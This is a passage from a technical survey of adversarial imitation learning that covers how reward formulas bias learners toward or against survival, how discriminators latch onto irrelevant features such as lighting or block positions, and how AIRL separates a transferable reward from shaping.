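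Training the discriminator further does not remove the problem. Suppose the learner already copies the expert perfectly, so that D is 0.5 for both of the expert's moves. The expert's path then returns 1.38, but adding a loop raises the return to 2.05 if the backward move still earns nothing, so the learner can increase its return by departing from the expert's path.

### Rewarding what comes after the end

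Kostrikov and colleagues proposed discriminator-actor-critic (DAC), which learns a reward for the time after an episode ends. When a learner's episode or an expert's demonstration ends, DAC moves it into an extra state, called an absorbing state, where it stays forever. An extra input marks this state for the discriminator, which scores it like any other. If the expert finishes sooner than the learner, the expert spends more time in the absorbing state, so D there rises above 0.5 and finishing becomes worth more.

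Adding the absorbing state to the loop example makes every path last forever, so with γ = 0.99 both occupancy measures sum to 100. The ideal discriminator gives a reward of 0.409 for moving from 1 to 2, 0.703 for reaching the goal and 0.703 for each step after that. The expert's path returns 70.03 and the looping path 69.05, so the learner now does better by going straight to the goal.

The difference appeared in tests with a simulated robot arm that had to reach for blocks or push them together. Kostrikov and colleagues recorded 600 demonstrations from people wearing virtual reality headsets. The learner failed completely with GAIL's reward and no absorbing state, while DAC learned quickly from the same recordings.

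DAC also needs less interaction with the environment than GAIL, about a tenth as much on average. GAIL discards the learner's old data after each round and can take up to 25 million steps to reach its final performance. DAC stores every step and trains both the policy and the discriminator on samples from them, recomputing the reward of each old step with the latest discriminator. Strictly, each old step should be weighted in proportion to how likely the current policy is to produce it. Kostrikov and colleagues left out this correction because it is hard to estimate, and found that the method worked without it. DAC outperformed GAIL on every benchmark task within the first million steps.

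The saving comes from reusing data. Jena and colleagues built a version of DAC that learns only from fresh runs, and it was slower than GAIL, perhaps because it has an additional reward to learn. *TAD* (2026), which trains robot policies on a teacher's recordings, reuses old data for its discriminator but updates the policy only on the latest runs.

### Rewards that can take either sign

Jena and colleagues proposed the simpler remedy of using AIRL's ℓ as the reward. They call it a neutral reward because it can be positive or negative. Suppose an idealised discriminator gives a reward of R for the expert's action and 0 for any other. A learner that copies the expert until the last step and then alternates between wrong and right actions earns at least as much as the expert once γ is 0.618 or higher, and values used in practice are close to 1. If wrong actions instead receive −R, each wrong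 action and the right one that follows it add up to a negative discounted reward, so the expert's path is better for every γ. Ending the episode early with a wrong action is also worse than finishing the task.

They tested this in five grid worlds. In the first two, an episode ends only at the goal. In the other three it can also end in failure, for example when the learner opens the wrong door or steps into lava. The success rates come from three training runs with 20 trials each.

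| Reward | Empty room | Door and key | Four doors | Two doors in order | Lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| log D | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| DAC | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| ℓ | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

In the four-door task, DAC did no better than a learner that opens a door at random. Jena and colleagues attribute this to the absorbing state, which is the same after success and failure. The loop example suggests this can matter a great deal, because 68.93 of the expert's return of 70.03 comes from steps after the episode ends. A learner that ended the episode the wrong way would collect nearly as much as the expert.

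The argument for ℓ assumes that the discriminator rewards right actions as much as it penalises wrong ones. In practice, a discriminator can usually distinguish an untrained learner from the expert easily, so ℓ is negative for most of the learner's actions and the learner can increase its total reward by ending the episode early. Wang and Li (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, compared eight reward formulas on six control tasks, with scores scaled so that the expert scores 1. On Ant, Hopper and Walker2d, the learner trained with ℓ scored 0.014, −0.004 and −0.001, while the learner trained with −log(1 − D) scored 1.101, 1.007 and 1.069. The reward log D also failed on these three tasks. On HalfCheetah and Reacher, where episodes have a fixed length, all three formulas did well.

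Wang and Li concluded that GAIL's reward suits typical control tasks and that the neutral reward works only in particular kinds of task. The sign bias explains the results just as well. On Ant, Hopper and Walker2d, an episode can end early and staying upright is a large part of doing well, so a formula that rewards survival has an advantage before the discriminator has learned anything. Three bounded positive rewards, D, D² and √D, matched GAIL's formula. But e^D, which is never below 1 however poor the imitation, scored only 0.562 on Hopper and failed on Ant.

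Traffic simulation has the same problem. In *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation*, Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues (2025) train simulated vehicles with ℓ as the reward and end a vehicle's episode when it collides or leaves the road. Since ℓ is negative on average, vehicles often learn to end their episodes as fast as possible. An earlier driving system added 5 to every reward to prevent this. Konstantinidis and colleagues point out that a fixed constant gives less incentive to survive as the discriminator becomes more accurate, because ℓ becomes more negative. They instead recalculate the constant each training round to keep the average reward at a chosen target.

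They say the fixed constant leaves the best behaviour unchanged, but that is true only when episodes have equal length. By the shaping theorem, adding 5 per step is neutral if the final step also includes the constant for all the steps that would have followed. With γ = 0.99, the final step then adds 500. Without this correction, the constant rewards survival. That is sensible for vehicles, since real drivers rarely crash, but the bonus comes from the designers, not the demonstrations.

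### A comparison of half a million agents

Most papers on these methods change one component and leave the rest fixed, which makes it hard to tell what caused an improvement. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) ran the largest controlled study of what causes improvements. They built one program with more than 50 adjustable choices, including the reward formula, the reinforcement learning algorithm and the discriminator's size, and trained over 500,000 agents with randomly chosen settings.

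Eight of the ten tasks used demonstrations from trained agents. Five of these involved walking and running, and three involved a simulated five-fingered hand turning a pen, opening a door or hammering a nail. The other two repeated the door and hammer tasks with human demonstrations. Each learner got 11 demonstrations, with only every twentieth step kept. For each choice, Orsini and colleagues report the score that 5% of the random settings exceed, which is about what someone could expect from trying 13 settings and keeping the best.

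Their results confirm the sign bias. In five of the ten tasks, episodes vary in length and longer ones tend to go with better behaviour. On these tasks, −log(1 − D) did much better than the other formulas without the absorbing state, but lost that advantage with it. Orsini and colleagues conclude that reward bias drives much of the learning when the absorbing state is missing. Any score for GAIL's reward on Hopper, Walker2d, Ant or Humanoid without an absorbing state or fixed-length episodes is therefore weak evidence of imitation, including the scores Wang and Li reported.

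With the absorbing state in place, the best formula depended on the demonstrator. AIRL's ℓ did best on every task with machine demonstrations, with log D close behind, while −log(1 − D) did best on the two tasks with human demonstrations. FAIRL did so much worse than the others in the first round of experiments that Orsini and colleagues dropped it. They suspect the cause was its exponential term, which can produce enormous rewards, and capping the rewards did help it considerably. Among the other formulas, capping gave −log(1 − D) a small gain and did little for the rest.

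Orsini and colleagues guess that the human results arose because the learner could not match the demonstrations exactly. People pause to think, and these demonstrators could stop whenever they judged the task finished, while the learner's episodes always lasted exactly 200 steps. The reverse KL, which ℓ minimises, is infinite if the learner visits anything the expert never visits. The Jensen-Shannon divergence cannot exceed 0.69, so it penalises unavoidable differences less. Two tasks are too few to settle whether this explanation is right. The researchers are more certain that machine demonstrations are a poor substitute for human ones for comparing methods, although most papers test only on machine demonstrations.

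They also tested regularisers for the discriminator. Researchers had developed some specifically for adversarial training, such as the gradient penalty in DAC, which discourages sharp changes in the discriminator's output. Spectral normalisation, which limits how fast the output can change, did best overall. Two ordinary methods from supervised learning, dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training) and weight decay (keeping the network's weights small), did only slightly worse than spectral normalisation and as well as the gradient penalty. On the four easiest tasks, learners did very well with no regulariser. Regularisation mattered more on Humanoid and the hand tasks, and more for human demonstrations than for machine ones. Without a regulariser, the discriminator worked best when its learning rate was at most about a hundredth of the policy's.

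Rescaling the observations to a common range often mattered more than the reward formula or the reinforcement learning algorithm, though it helped on some tasks and hurt on others. Algorithms that reuse old data needed much less practice, as Kostrikov and colleagues had found. Starting from a cloned policy, which Ho and Ermon had suggested, barely helped on most tasks because the first updates relied on an untrained discriminator and quickly made the policy worse.

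Orsini and colleagues ranked all the settings by the task reward. Someone who uses imitation because they have no task reward cannot choose settings that way, and may not reach the scores in the study.

### A formula found by search

*On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to search for a better formula. The search began with the four formulas in the table above, written as short pieces of code. In each round, the program picked pairs of formulas and gave them to GPT-4.1-mini with their scores, and the model wrote new formulas that combined or modified them. The program then trained a policy on each new formula and kept the best for the next round.

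A formula's score depended on how closely the trained policy's runs matched the demonstrations. The measure was the Wasserstein distance, which comes from optimal transport. The search used a simplified version of the game Space Invaders and tried 200 formulas in three hours. The winner was

r = 0.5 × sigmoid(ℓ) × (tanh(ℓ) + 1)

where sigmoid(ℓ) is simply D, and tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The reward therefore lies between 0 and 1. In the left/right example it pays 0.443 for left and 0.039 for right, a ratio of about 11 to 1, compared with less than 3 to 1 for GAIL's formula.

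Chirra and colleagues call the resulting method Discovered Adversarial Imitation Learning (DAIL). On the game used for the search, its distance to the expert was 20% smaller than GAIL's and its return was 12.5% higher. It also beat all four starting formulas on two other simplified Atari games. On five simulated control tasks, it had the highest average score, though its median was slightly below that of ℓ. It still outperformed GAIL on Space Invaders with a different reinforcement learning algorithm. Across five regularisation settings for the discriminator, DAIL won three comparisons and lost two, including the one with no regulariser.

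The proposed explanation is that GAIL rewards bad behaviour too much. Most of the learner's pairs during training had ℓ between −1 and 0, and values near −2 were typical of a policy acting almost at random. At ℓ = −2, GAIL's formula gives a reward of 0.127 and DAIL's gives 0.002. Using only the sigmoid or only the tanh part of DAIL's formula gave worse results. A second search on the same game produced formulas of much the same shape.

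The new reward is still always positive, so it favours survival. In the loop example, it gives 0.25 for moving from 1 to 2 and 0.533 for reaching the goal. The expert's path has a return of 0.78, and the looping path has a return of 1.01. Chirra and colleagues gave the control tasks a fixed length, which avoids the problem, but let the games vary in length because fixing it hurt performance. They attribute the poor results of ℓ and log D on the games to episodes ending early, so part of DAIL's lead over those two formulas may come from the sign of its reward.

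Chirra and colleagues state that the formula does not correspond to a valid divergence and so has no theoretical guarantee. This may be too pessimistic. By the derivation in their appendix, maximising a reward minimises a divergence if the reward is minus the slope of some convex function of ρ_learner / ρ_expert. Any reward that always rises with ℓ, including this one, meets that condition. The divergence has no established name, and the argument assumes an ideal discriminator and episodes of equal length, as it does for GAIL.

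Chirra and colleagues presented the work at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. They did not have the computing budget to test the full set of Atari games, and named larger collections of games as the next step. As of December 2026, no other group appears to have published a test of the formula.

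## What the discriminator learns to tell apart

All these reward formulas rely on the discriminator's estimate of how the expert's behaviour differs from the learner's. But the discriminator can lower its training loss by using any difference between the two sets of data, including the lighting, the position of an object or the colour of a robot's gripper. The learner may then get a low reward for something that is irrelevant to the task and that it cannot change.

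*PDM* gives a current example from humanoid robots that learn from recordings of people. Software first maps the human motion onto the robot's body, which can leave the feet sliding across the floor or sinking into it. The discriminator can identify the recordings by these flaws, regardless of how well the robot moves. In *KlaskTron-IL*, the size of the actions alone may have been enough to distinguish the expert from the learner.

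### Why the problem grows as the learner improves

Suppose a robot arm has to pick up a block. The expert holds the block in 50% of its frames, and 90% of its frames are brightly lit. The learner's frames are brightly lit 10% of the time. If lighting and holding are independent, the ideal log-ratio ℓ is the sum of a lighting term and a holding term. For a dim frame, the lighting term is log(0.1 / 0.9) = −2.20 throughout training. For a frame in which the arm holds the block, the holding term is log(0.5 / 0.01) = 3.91 when the learner holds the block in 1% of its frames, but falls to log(0.5 / 0.45) = 0.11 when the learner holds it in 45%.

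Under GAIL's formula, holding the block in a dim frame earns 1.83 more than not holding it at first, but only 0.02 more later. If the lighting were the same in both sets of data, these differences would be 3.52 and 0.10. Some of this fall is normal, since the rewards should even out as the learner approaches the expert. But the mismatch in lighting removes about half of the incentive at first and four-fifths of it later. Using ℓ itself as the reward would preserve the incentive in this ideal case, because every dim frame loses the same 2.20, but that constant penalty would encourage the learner to end episodes early.

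The problem is worse in practice because a real discriminator is a network trained on limited data. Żołna, Reed and colleagues argued in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2019) that it can use both task-relevant and irrelevant features at the start of training. As the learner improves, the relevant features become less predictive, so the discriminator relies more on the irrelevant ones, and the learner's performance can then decline. An image generator could remove such a difference because it controls every pixel, but a robot's policy cannot control the brightness of the room or the objects' starting positions.

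### Robot arms and distractor blocks

Żołna and colleagues tested this on two simulated robot arms with cameras. People controlled the arms remotely to record 100 demonstrations for each task. The four main tasks were lifting a block, stacking blocks, stacking a banana-shaped object and inserting one object into another. The learners received no task reward.

Ordinary GAIL failed on these four tasks, though it could lift a block when no other objects were around. Behavioural cloning partly solved the lifting task but none of the others. The researchers' method, TRAIL, reached the expert's level on all four.

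They then added two extra blocks to the lifting task and compared TRAIL with a stronger version of GAIL, which restarts an episode once the discriminator's score has stayed above the episode's median for ten steps. Restarting keeps successful behaviour rare in the learner's data, so the discriminator can still associate success with the expert. The task score was the number of steps, out of 200, for which the task was solved. With the extra blocks, the score for this version of GAIL fell from about 165 to about 30, while TRAIL's rose from about 155 to about 180.

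The discriminator had memorised where the blocks started in the 100 demonstrations. Two further tests support this explanation:

- When the learner's training episodes began with block positions copied from the demonstrations, GAIL did much better, because the positions no longer identified the expert.
- On 25 new demonstrations, GAIL's discriminator gave scores below 0.5, classing them as the learner's, while its scores for the training demonstrations approached 1. TRAIL's discriminator scored both sets similarly.

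In another test, the expert's gripper was a different colour from the learner's. GAIL's performance dropped, while TRAIL still solved the task.

Good performance does not prove that the reward is informative. Żołna and colleagues also trained a learner on a fixed reward of 1 for every expert frame and 0 for every learner frame, which did not distinguish the learner's better actions from its worse ones. This learner still earned about half of TRAIL's score on plain lifting, presumably because it stored the demonstrations with its own experience and could learn from their rewards. It learned nothing useful when the extra blocks were present.

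### Unlearning the first frames

TRAIL uses the first 10 frames of each episode. Neither the expert nor the learner has made any progress on the task by then, so any difference between their frames should be irrelevant. TRAIL measures the discriminator's accuracy on these frames and, if it is 50% or higher, reverses the training objective for them so that the discriminator unlearns whatever feature it was using. TRAIL also uses the early restarts described above.

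The designer needs to know which frames contain no task behaviour, but does not need to list the irrelevant features. In tests on two tasks, any number of early frames from 1 to 20 worked, and performance declined gradually with more. Frames of an arm moving at random worked about as well, but collecting them requires access to the expert's original set-up. The method cannot detect a difference that appears only later in an episode, such as a human operator pausing before grasping a block. It could also remove useful information if the starting position matters to the task.

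TRAIL also depended on random changes to the images, such as cropping them or altering their brightness. Without these changes, its score with the extra blocks fell from about 180 to about 10.

Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, trace the problem to GAIL's labels, which train the discriminator to give all of the learner's frames a low score, even when the learner has succeeded. They treat those frames as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures. If half of them are successes, subtracting half of the expert's average loss from the learner's average loss leaves an estimate of the loss from the failures alone. On a task of lifting an object, GAIL's discriminator recognised fewer and fewer new demonstrations during training, while theirs continued to recognise them all. Their method also did better than GAIL when the other objects were shaped differently in the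 demonstrations. But the designer has to guess the proportion of successes, which changes as the learner improves. If the guess is too low, the discriminator classes everything as failure, and if it is too high, everything as success.

### Causal confusion is an error in the policy

A cloned policy can also rely on the wrong feature. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy trained on images that include the dashboard may learn to brake only when the light is on. It predicts the recorded actions well but drives badly, because the light comes on only when the car is already braking. A policy trained on the same images with the dashboard hidden has to use the view of the road, and it drives well.

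de Haan and colleagues also cite an earlier driving experiment that compared policies with and without a record of the car's recent path. The policy with the record predicted held-out demonstrations better, but averaged 6.49 collisions compared with 3.38 for the other. Their remedy trains one network to work with any subset of its inputs, then finds the right subset by asking the expert about selected states or by measuring the task reward in trial runs.

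In adversarial imitation, practice can expose this error. If a car never brakes, its behaviour will soon differ from the expert's, and a sound discriminator will penalise it. But if the discriminator relies on the wrong feature, it gives the wrong reward, and further practice only trains the learner on that reward.

### Restricting the discriminator

A gradient penalty smooths the discriminator's output, so a small improvement in behaviour can still earn a slightly higher reward. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) shows why this matters with an experiment that paused a policy while its discriminator kept training. It reports unstable rewards even though the behaviour was no longer changing. *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) concludes that methods which reuse old data need a limit on the discriminator's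 slope to reach expert performance efficiently on hard control tasks. Orsini's larger study found regularisers unnecessary on its easiest tasks.

Such a penalty makes the reward smoother without making it more relevant. A dark gripper and a light one look so different that even a smooth function can separate them. In Żołna's tests, spectral normalisation helped slightly but still failed with the extra blocks. No general limit on the network could solve that problem, because the discriminator has to detect the target block's position while ignoring the other blocks. Strong regularisation can even make the problem worse if the irrelevant feature is easier to learn.

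*Variational Discriminator Bottleneck* (Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues, 2018) limits how much information the discriminator can use. An encoder compresses each input into a set of numbers and adds noise to them, and the classifier sees only the result. Telling two equally common classes apart perfectly takes one bit of information, so a limit below one bit prevents perfect separation. During training, the penalty on information grows when the encoder exceeds the limit and shrinks when the encoder is below it.

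They tested this on a simulated humanoid that learned each skill from a single recording of a person. The table gives the average joint-angle error in radians, so lower is better.

| Method | Backflip | Dance | Run | Spin kick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 3.01 | 2.93 | 2.63 | 2.88 |
| GAIL | 0.74 | 1.31 | 0.17 | 1.07 |
| GAIL with gradient penalty | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| GAIL with bottleneck | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
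| GAIL with both | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Hand-written reward | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

With the bottleneck, the humanoid also learned to run from video alone, which it could not do with GAIL. The discriminator with the bottleneck responded mainly to the part of the image around the character, while the responses of GAIL's discriminator showed less of a pattern.

That video came from a simulation and contained little else that could mislead the discriminator. A bottleneck limits how much information the encoder keeps, but training determines which information that is. If the colour of the gripper separates expert from learner better than anything else, training favours keeping it.

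### Changing the demonstrations

Demonstrations from several sources can help identify irrelevant features. If the light is bright in one laboratory's recordings and dim in another's, brightness is a poor guide to expert behaviour across both. Ovinnikov and Buhmann (2023), in *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance*, use a penalty based on this idea. For each source, it measures how much scaling the discriminator's output slightly up or down would change its loss. A large change means the discriminator is not equally well fitted to every source, probably because it relies on a feature whose relation to expert behaviour varies between them.

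On four simulated walking and running tasks, GAIL with this invariance penalty scored higher than GAIL with a gradient penalty. On the Ant task, the average return was 4,291 with the invariance penalty, 3,292 with the gradient penalty and 2,163 with neither. These tasks had no deliberately added irrelevant features, so the results are only indirect evidence that the penalty removes such features.

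A second experiment, on a simple navigation task, used experts who travelled through different intermediate points. Across penalty strengths and training settings, the penalty improved the average score in 16 of 32 comparisons and lowered it in the other 16, although Ovinnikov and Buhmann describe the benefit as consistent. The method also cannot detect an irrelevant feature that all the demonstrations share. If every laboratory used a dark gripper, dark grippers would appear to be a reliable sign of expertise.

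*SD2AIL* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) creates extra demonstrations with a diffusion model, which generates data by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. The same model serves as the discriminator, giving a high score to state-action pairs whose added noise it predicts well. SD2AIL keeps a generated pair only if its score exceeds the average for the real demonstrations, and then trains on seven generated pairs for every real one.

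With one real demonstration, the learner's peak return exceeded the expert's on both Hopper (3,441 compared with 3,402) and HalfCheetah (5,885 compared with 4,663). The learned reward also tracked the task reward more closely than the reward learned by DiffAIL, an earlier method with a diffusion discriminator but no generated demonstrations. On Hopper, the correlation was 0.90, compared with 0.77 for DiffAIL. Part of the improvement came from more often showing the discriminator the demonstrations it scored poorly. On Walker, this change alone gave a peak return of 4,907, the generated data alone gave 4,557, and the two together gave 5,743.

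More data should make it harder for the discriminator to memorise a few recordings. But the diffusion model learns from those same recordings, so if they all show a dark gripper, the generated ones will too. Li and colleagues tested only tasks in which the learner receives measurements such as joint angles, not images that could contain distracting objects.

*PDM* trains one policy to follow the human recordings in the simulator and a second to learn the task. The discriminator compares the two policies' movements. Both policies obey the same simulated physics, so the discriminator cannot tell them apart by errors such as feet that sink into the floor. This requires reproducing the demonstrations in the learner's environment, which is possible for a recorded walk but harder for a task the robot cannot yet do.

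### What the 2026 theory adds

Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, Zhou and colleagues' error bound is 1/K + 1/N, where K is the number of practice episodes and N is the number of demonstrations. With 10,000 episodes and 100 demonstrations, the bound is 0.0001 + 0.01. Almost all of the error then comes from the shortage of demonstrations, so more practice would barely reduce it.

Of their two penalties, the one on departures from a reference policy reduces the error from imperfect planning. The one on large rewards charges for the square of the reward, averaged over the expert's and learner's visits, and limits the effect of chance features in the data. With equal weight on the two sets of visits, the best reward for a pair works out as

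r = (2/α) × (2D − 1)

where α is the strength of the penalty. The reward can never leave the range from −2/α to 2/α, however confident the discriminator is. But if the lighting gives the learner away in every frame, every frame still earns −2/α whatever the learner does. The penalty limits the size of the reward and does not affect which feature determines it.

Earlier work had proved that no method for ordinary imitation, which has no penalties, can achieve such a fast rate in general when the expert acts partly at random. Weaker penalties bring the objective closer to ordinary imitation but make the constants in the bound larger.

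Xu and colleagues, in their 2026 study of pretraining, proved a bound that traces the small benefit of starting from a cloned policy to the untrained reward. They propose initialising the reward from the cloned policy as well, using

r(s, a) = log π_clone(a | s)

If the cloned policy brakes with probability 0.9 and accelerates with probability 0.1, braking starts with a reward of −0.11 and accelerating with −2.30.

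The justification assumes that the expert favours better actions without always taking the best one, as in Ziebart's model. For such an expert, the logarithm of an action's probability equals the action's true reward plus a potential-based shaping term. Shaping of this kind preserves the differences in value between policies, so the logarithm is as useful as the true reward for comparing policies. In tests on eight simulated control tasks, training was about as slow with only the policy pretrained as with no pretraining, but it was faster and more stable when both were pretrained.

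The proof covers only environments small enough to list every state and action. The bound grows when the cloned policy often visits states the expert rarely visits. The initial reward also inherits the cloned policy's mistakes. If the policy brakes only when the dashboard light is on, the reward penalises braking when the light is off, and later training has to correct this.

### When accuracy and success come apart

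*TAD*, published in October 2026, trained a robot policy with 7 billion parameters that takes images and written instructions as input. The policy had to pick up an object and put it on a plate in a simulator. The teacher succeeded in 93.8% of trials. The student, which had already learned from other demonstrations, succeeded in 26.2% before *TAD*'s training.

The first discriminator used the robot's state and actions. Within a few steps of training, its accuracy approached 99.8%, but the student's success rate was 25.4%. Training the discriminator less reduced its accuracy to 70–80%, and the success rate stayed at about 26%. A third version used only the positions of the robot's eight joints, with a different reward formula and more regularisation. Its accuracy was about 78%, and the success rate was 26.2%.

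Changing how the policy learned improved the results. With the third version's discriminator settings and a policy learning rate 25 times higher, the success rate reached 68.8%. Updating the policy four times on each batch of data, in a longer run, raised it to 76.6%. Adding a gradient penalty instead gave 69.1%. The researchers did not match these runs for length or repeat them with different random seeds, so the effect of each change is uncertain. Still, a policy that fails to improve may have a poor reward or may be learning too slowly from a usable one, and the discriminator's accuracy does not show which.

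A temporary peak in success rate during training also proves little. One student that received random numbers as its reward peaked at 42% in training runs. These runs include randomness in the policy's actions, so the figure is not directly comparable with the test results.

The final discriminator also had too little information to judge the task, because joint positions do not show where the object is or whether the gripper is holding it. The object reached the plate at some point in 76.6% of trials but was still there at the end in only 58.6%. In one trial from an earlier stage of training, the robot put the object on the plate, then picked it up again and took it away.

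## Learning a reward that still works when the environment changes

Even a discriminator that uses only relevant features can produce a reward that fails in a new environment. Suppose an expert chooses between two doors, with the goal behind the right door and a dead end behind the left, and goes right in every recording. A reward for choosing the right door explains the recordings perfectly, and so does a reward for being at the goal. If someone swaps the goal and the dead end, a learner trained on the first reward walks into the dead end, while a learner trained on the second goes left and reaches the goal.

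The two rewards differ only by potential-based shaping. Suppose being at the goal earns 2, everything else earns 0, and γ = 0.9. If the goal has a potential of 2 and every other state has a potential of 0, shaping adds 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 to the move through the right door and subtracts 2 at the goal. This leaves a reward of 1.8 for going right and 0 for being at the goal. The change is harmless as long as the added term depends on the state the learner reaches. But a reward that depends only on the current state and action must assign the 1.8 to the action "right", so it still rewards going right after the swap.

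Fu, Luo and Levine designed AIRL to avoid this problem. On their project page, they give the example of learning a reward in a laboratory and using it in a home. They call a reward disentangled if it has the same optimal policy as the true reward under every set of dynamics in question. The dynamics are the rules that determine which state follows each action.

### Giving the discriminator the policy's probabilities

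GAIL's discriminator has to estimate the log-ratio ℓ from samples, and ℓ depends on both the expert and the learner. Yet half of this is already known, because the learner's policy outputs the probability of each action. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, proposed putting that probability directly into the discriminator. Theirs judges a complete path τ:

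D(τ) = p(τ) / (p(τ) + q(τ)), where p(τ) = e^(R(τ)) / Z

Here q(τ) is the learner's probability of taking the path, R(τ) is its learned reward, and Z is the sum of e^R over all paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. So p is Ziebart's model of the expert. If the environment involves chance, its transition probabilities appear in both p and q and cancel.

In practice, this is an ordinary classifier with log q subtracted from its raw output and log Z as an adjustable constant. The benefit is that the best value of p no longer depends on the learner. In the earlier left/right example, where the expert goes left 80% of the time, the best values are:

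| Learner's left/right probabilities | D for left | D for right | log p for left | log p for right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.615 | 0.286 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.22 | −1.61 |

Even when D is 0.5 for both actions, log p still shows that the expert prefers left.

Finn and colleagues proved that training this discriminator is equivalent to guided cost learning, an earlier method for fitting Ziebart's model when the dynamics are unknown. Instead of solving a planning problem to calculate Z exactly, guided cost learning estimates it from sampled paths, weighting each one to correct for how often the sampling produces it. The proof has three parts:

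1. The value of Z that minimises the classifier's loss is this same estimate.
2. With that Z, the classifier's gradient for the reward is the gradient that makes the demonstrations more likely under Ziebart's model.
3. The policy's objective is the learned reward plus entropy, which draws the samples towards the paths that contribute most to Z.

Finn's paper was purely theoretical. When Fu and colleagues implemented the method, it failed on all but the simplest of four control tasks. On Half-Cheetah, it scored −670.7, while random actions scored −988.4 and the expert 1,811.2. Fu and colleagues found that a discriminator for whole paths overfits easily. With 50 demonstrations, it has only 50 examples of the expert to learn from.

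### Scoring one step at a time

AIRL applies the same idea to single steps, which gives it many more examples:

D(s, a) = e^(f(s, a)) / (e^(f(s, a)) + π(a | s))

The function f is what the discriminator learns, and π(a | s) comes from the policy. Since D / (1 − D) = e^f / π, AIRL's reward is

log D − log(1 − D) = f(s, a) − log π(a | s)

The average of −log π over the policy's own choices is its entropy, so the learner maximises f plus an entropy bonus.

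When the learner matches the expert, the best D is 0.5, so e^f must equal π. Since π is then the expert's policy, f(s, a) = log π_expert(a | s). For an expert who follows Ziebart's model, this logarithm is the action's advantage. The advantage is the return from taking the action minus the value of the state, with the entropy bonus included in both.

The advantage is a valid reward because the expert's policy is optimal under it. But it transfers poorly to a new environment, because it scores each action by what the expert would have done in the old one. In the door example, an expert who follows Ziebart's model goes right 86% of the time, so f is −0.15 for right and −1.95 for left. f is 0 at the goal, where there are no choices left. A learner trained on these rewards after the swap would still go right.

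### Separating the reward from the shaping

To make the reward portable, Fu and colleagues split f into two functions:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here g takes only the state as input. The other two terms have the form of potential-based shaping, with h as the potential. After training, g can be used on its own as the reward in a new environment.

The classifier does best when f equals the advantage, which depends on where the action leads. Since g does not receive the action or the next state, h has to account for that dependence, so it learns the shaping even though no part of the training explicitly assigns it to h. In the door example, one solution is g = 2 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, with h equal to 2 at the goal, 1.95 at the start and 0 at the dead end. Then f is 0 + 0.9 × 2 − 1.95 = −0.15 for right and 0 + 0 − 1.95 = −1.95 for left, as required. Here h gives the value of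 each state, and g rewards being at the goal whichever door leads there.

### When the split recovers the true reward

Fu and colleagues proved that g equals the true reward plus a constant, and h equals the state's value plus a constant, under these conditions:

- The true reward depends only on the state, and so does g.
- The dynamics are deterministic, so each action in a given state always leads to the same next state.
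- The expert is optimal for the true reward plus an entropy bonus.
- Training has reached its optimum, so f equals the advantage.
- The environment is decomposable.

An environment is decomposable if every state is linked to every other. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if both are linked to the same third state.

The proof starts by setting f equal to the advantage, with r for the true reward and V for the value:

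g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)

Moving everything that depends on s to the left gives

[g(s) − h(s)] − [r(s) − V(s)] = γ[V(s′) − h(s′)]

The left side does not involve s′, so the right side must be the same for every state that can follow s. This means V − h has the same value in any two linked states, and decomposability extends this to all states. So h differs from V only by a constant. Substituting this back shows that g also differs from r only by a constant.

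Decomposability matters, for example, on a chessboard where every move goes from a white square to a black one or back. If black squares have a potential of 1 and white squares 0, then with γ = 0.9 the shaping adds 0.9 to the reward on every white square and subtracts 1 on every black one. The new reward still depends only on the state, and it explains the expert's moves as well as the true reward does. But in a new environment where the learner can stand still, it earns an extra 9 in discounted reward by waiting on a white square forever. Allowing the expert to stand still in the original environment removes the ambiguity, because each square is then linked to its neighbours.

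The door example is not fully decomposable either, because no move leads back to the start. The value of g at the start is therefore arbitrary. But the goal and the dead end are linked, so the recordings still show that the goal is worth 2 more than the dead end, which is enough to choose the correct door after the swap.

The other conditions also matter in practice. The *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (AIRL)* documentation in the open-source library `imitation` states that "the expert policy must be stochastic". If the expert never takes some action, that action's log-probability is minus infinity, and no finite f can match it. The leftover constant is harmless only when all episodes have the same length.

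With random dynamics, f is only an estimate of the advantage based on one sampled next state. Fu and colleagues state a second theorem that does not require deterministic dynamics. Under this theorem, if the expert's policy is optimal for a state-only reward and the dynamics are decomposable, that reward is disentangled. But the proof uses a separate equation for each possible next state, while random transitions give only one equation per action, for the average over next states. If every action in a state has the same random outcomes, the potentials of those outcomes can differ without affecting the expert's behaviour.

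They also claim the converse, that a reward which is disentangled under all dynamics must depend only on the state. Their proof gives a counterexample for rewards that depend on the action, but it doesn't rule out a shaping term calculated from the state actually reached, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged under any dynamics.

### The 2017 experiments

The first test used environments with 16 states, four actions and random transitions. The true reward was 1 for taking any action in one particular state. AIRL with a state-only g recovered this reward up to a constant, while a version whose g also took the action as input learned a shaped reward. The state-only result is encouraging because the theorem assumes deterministic transitions, which these environments lack.

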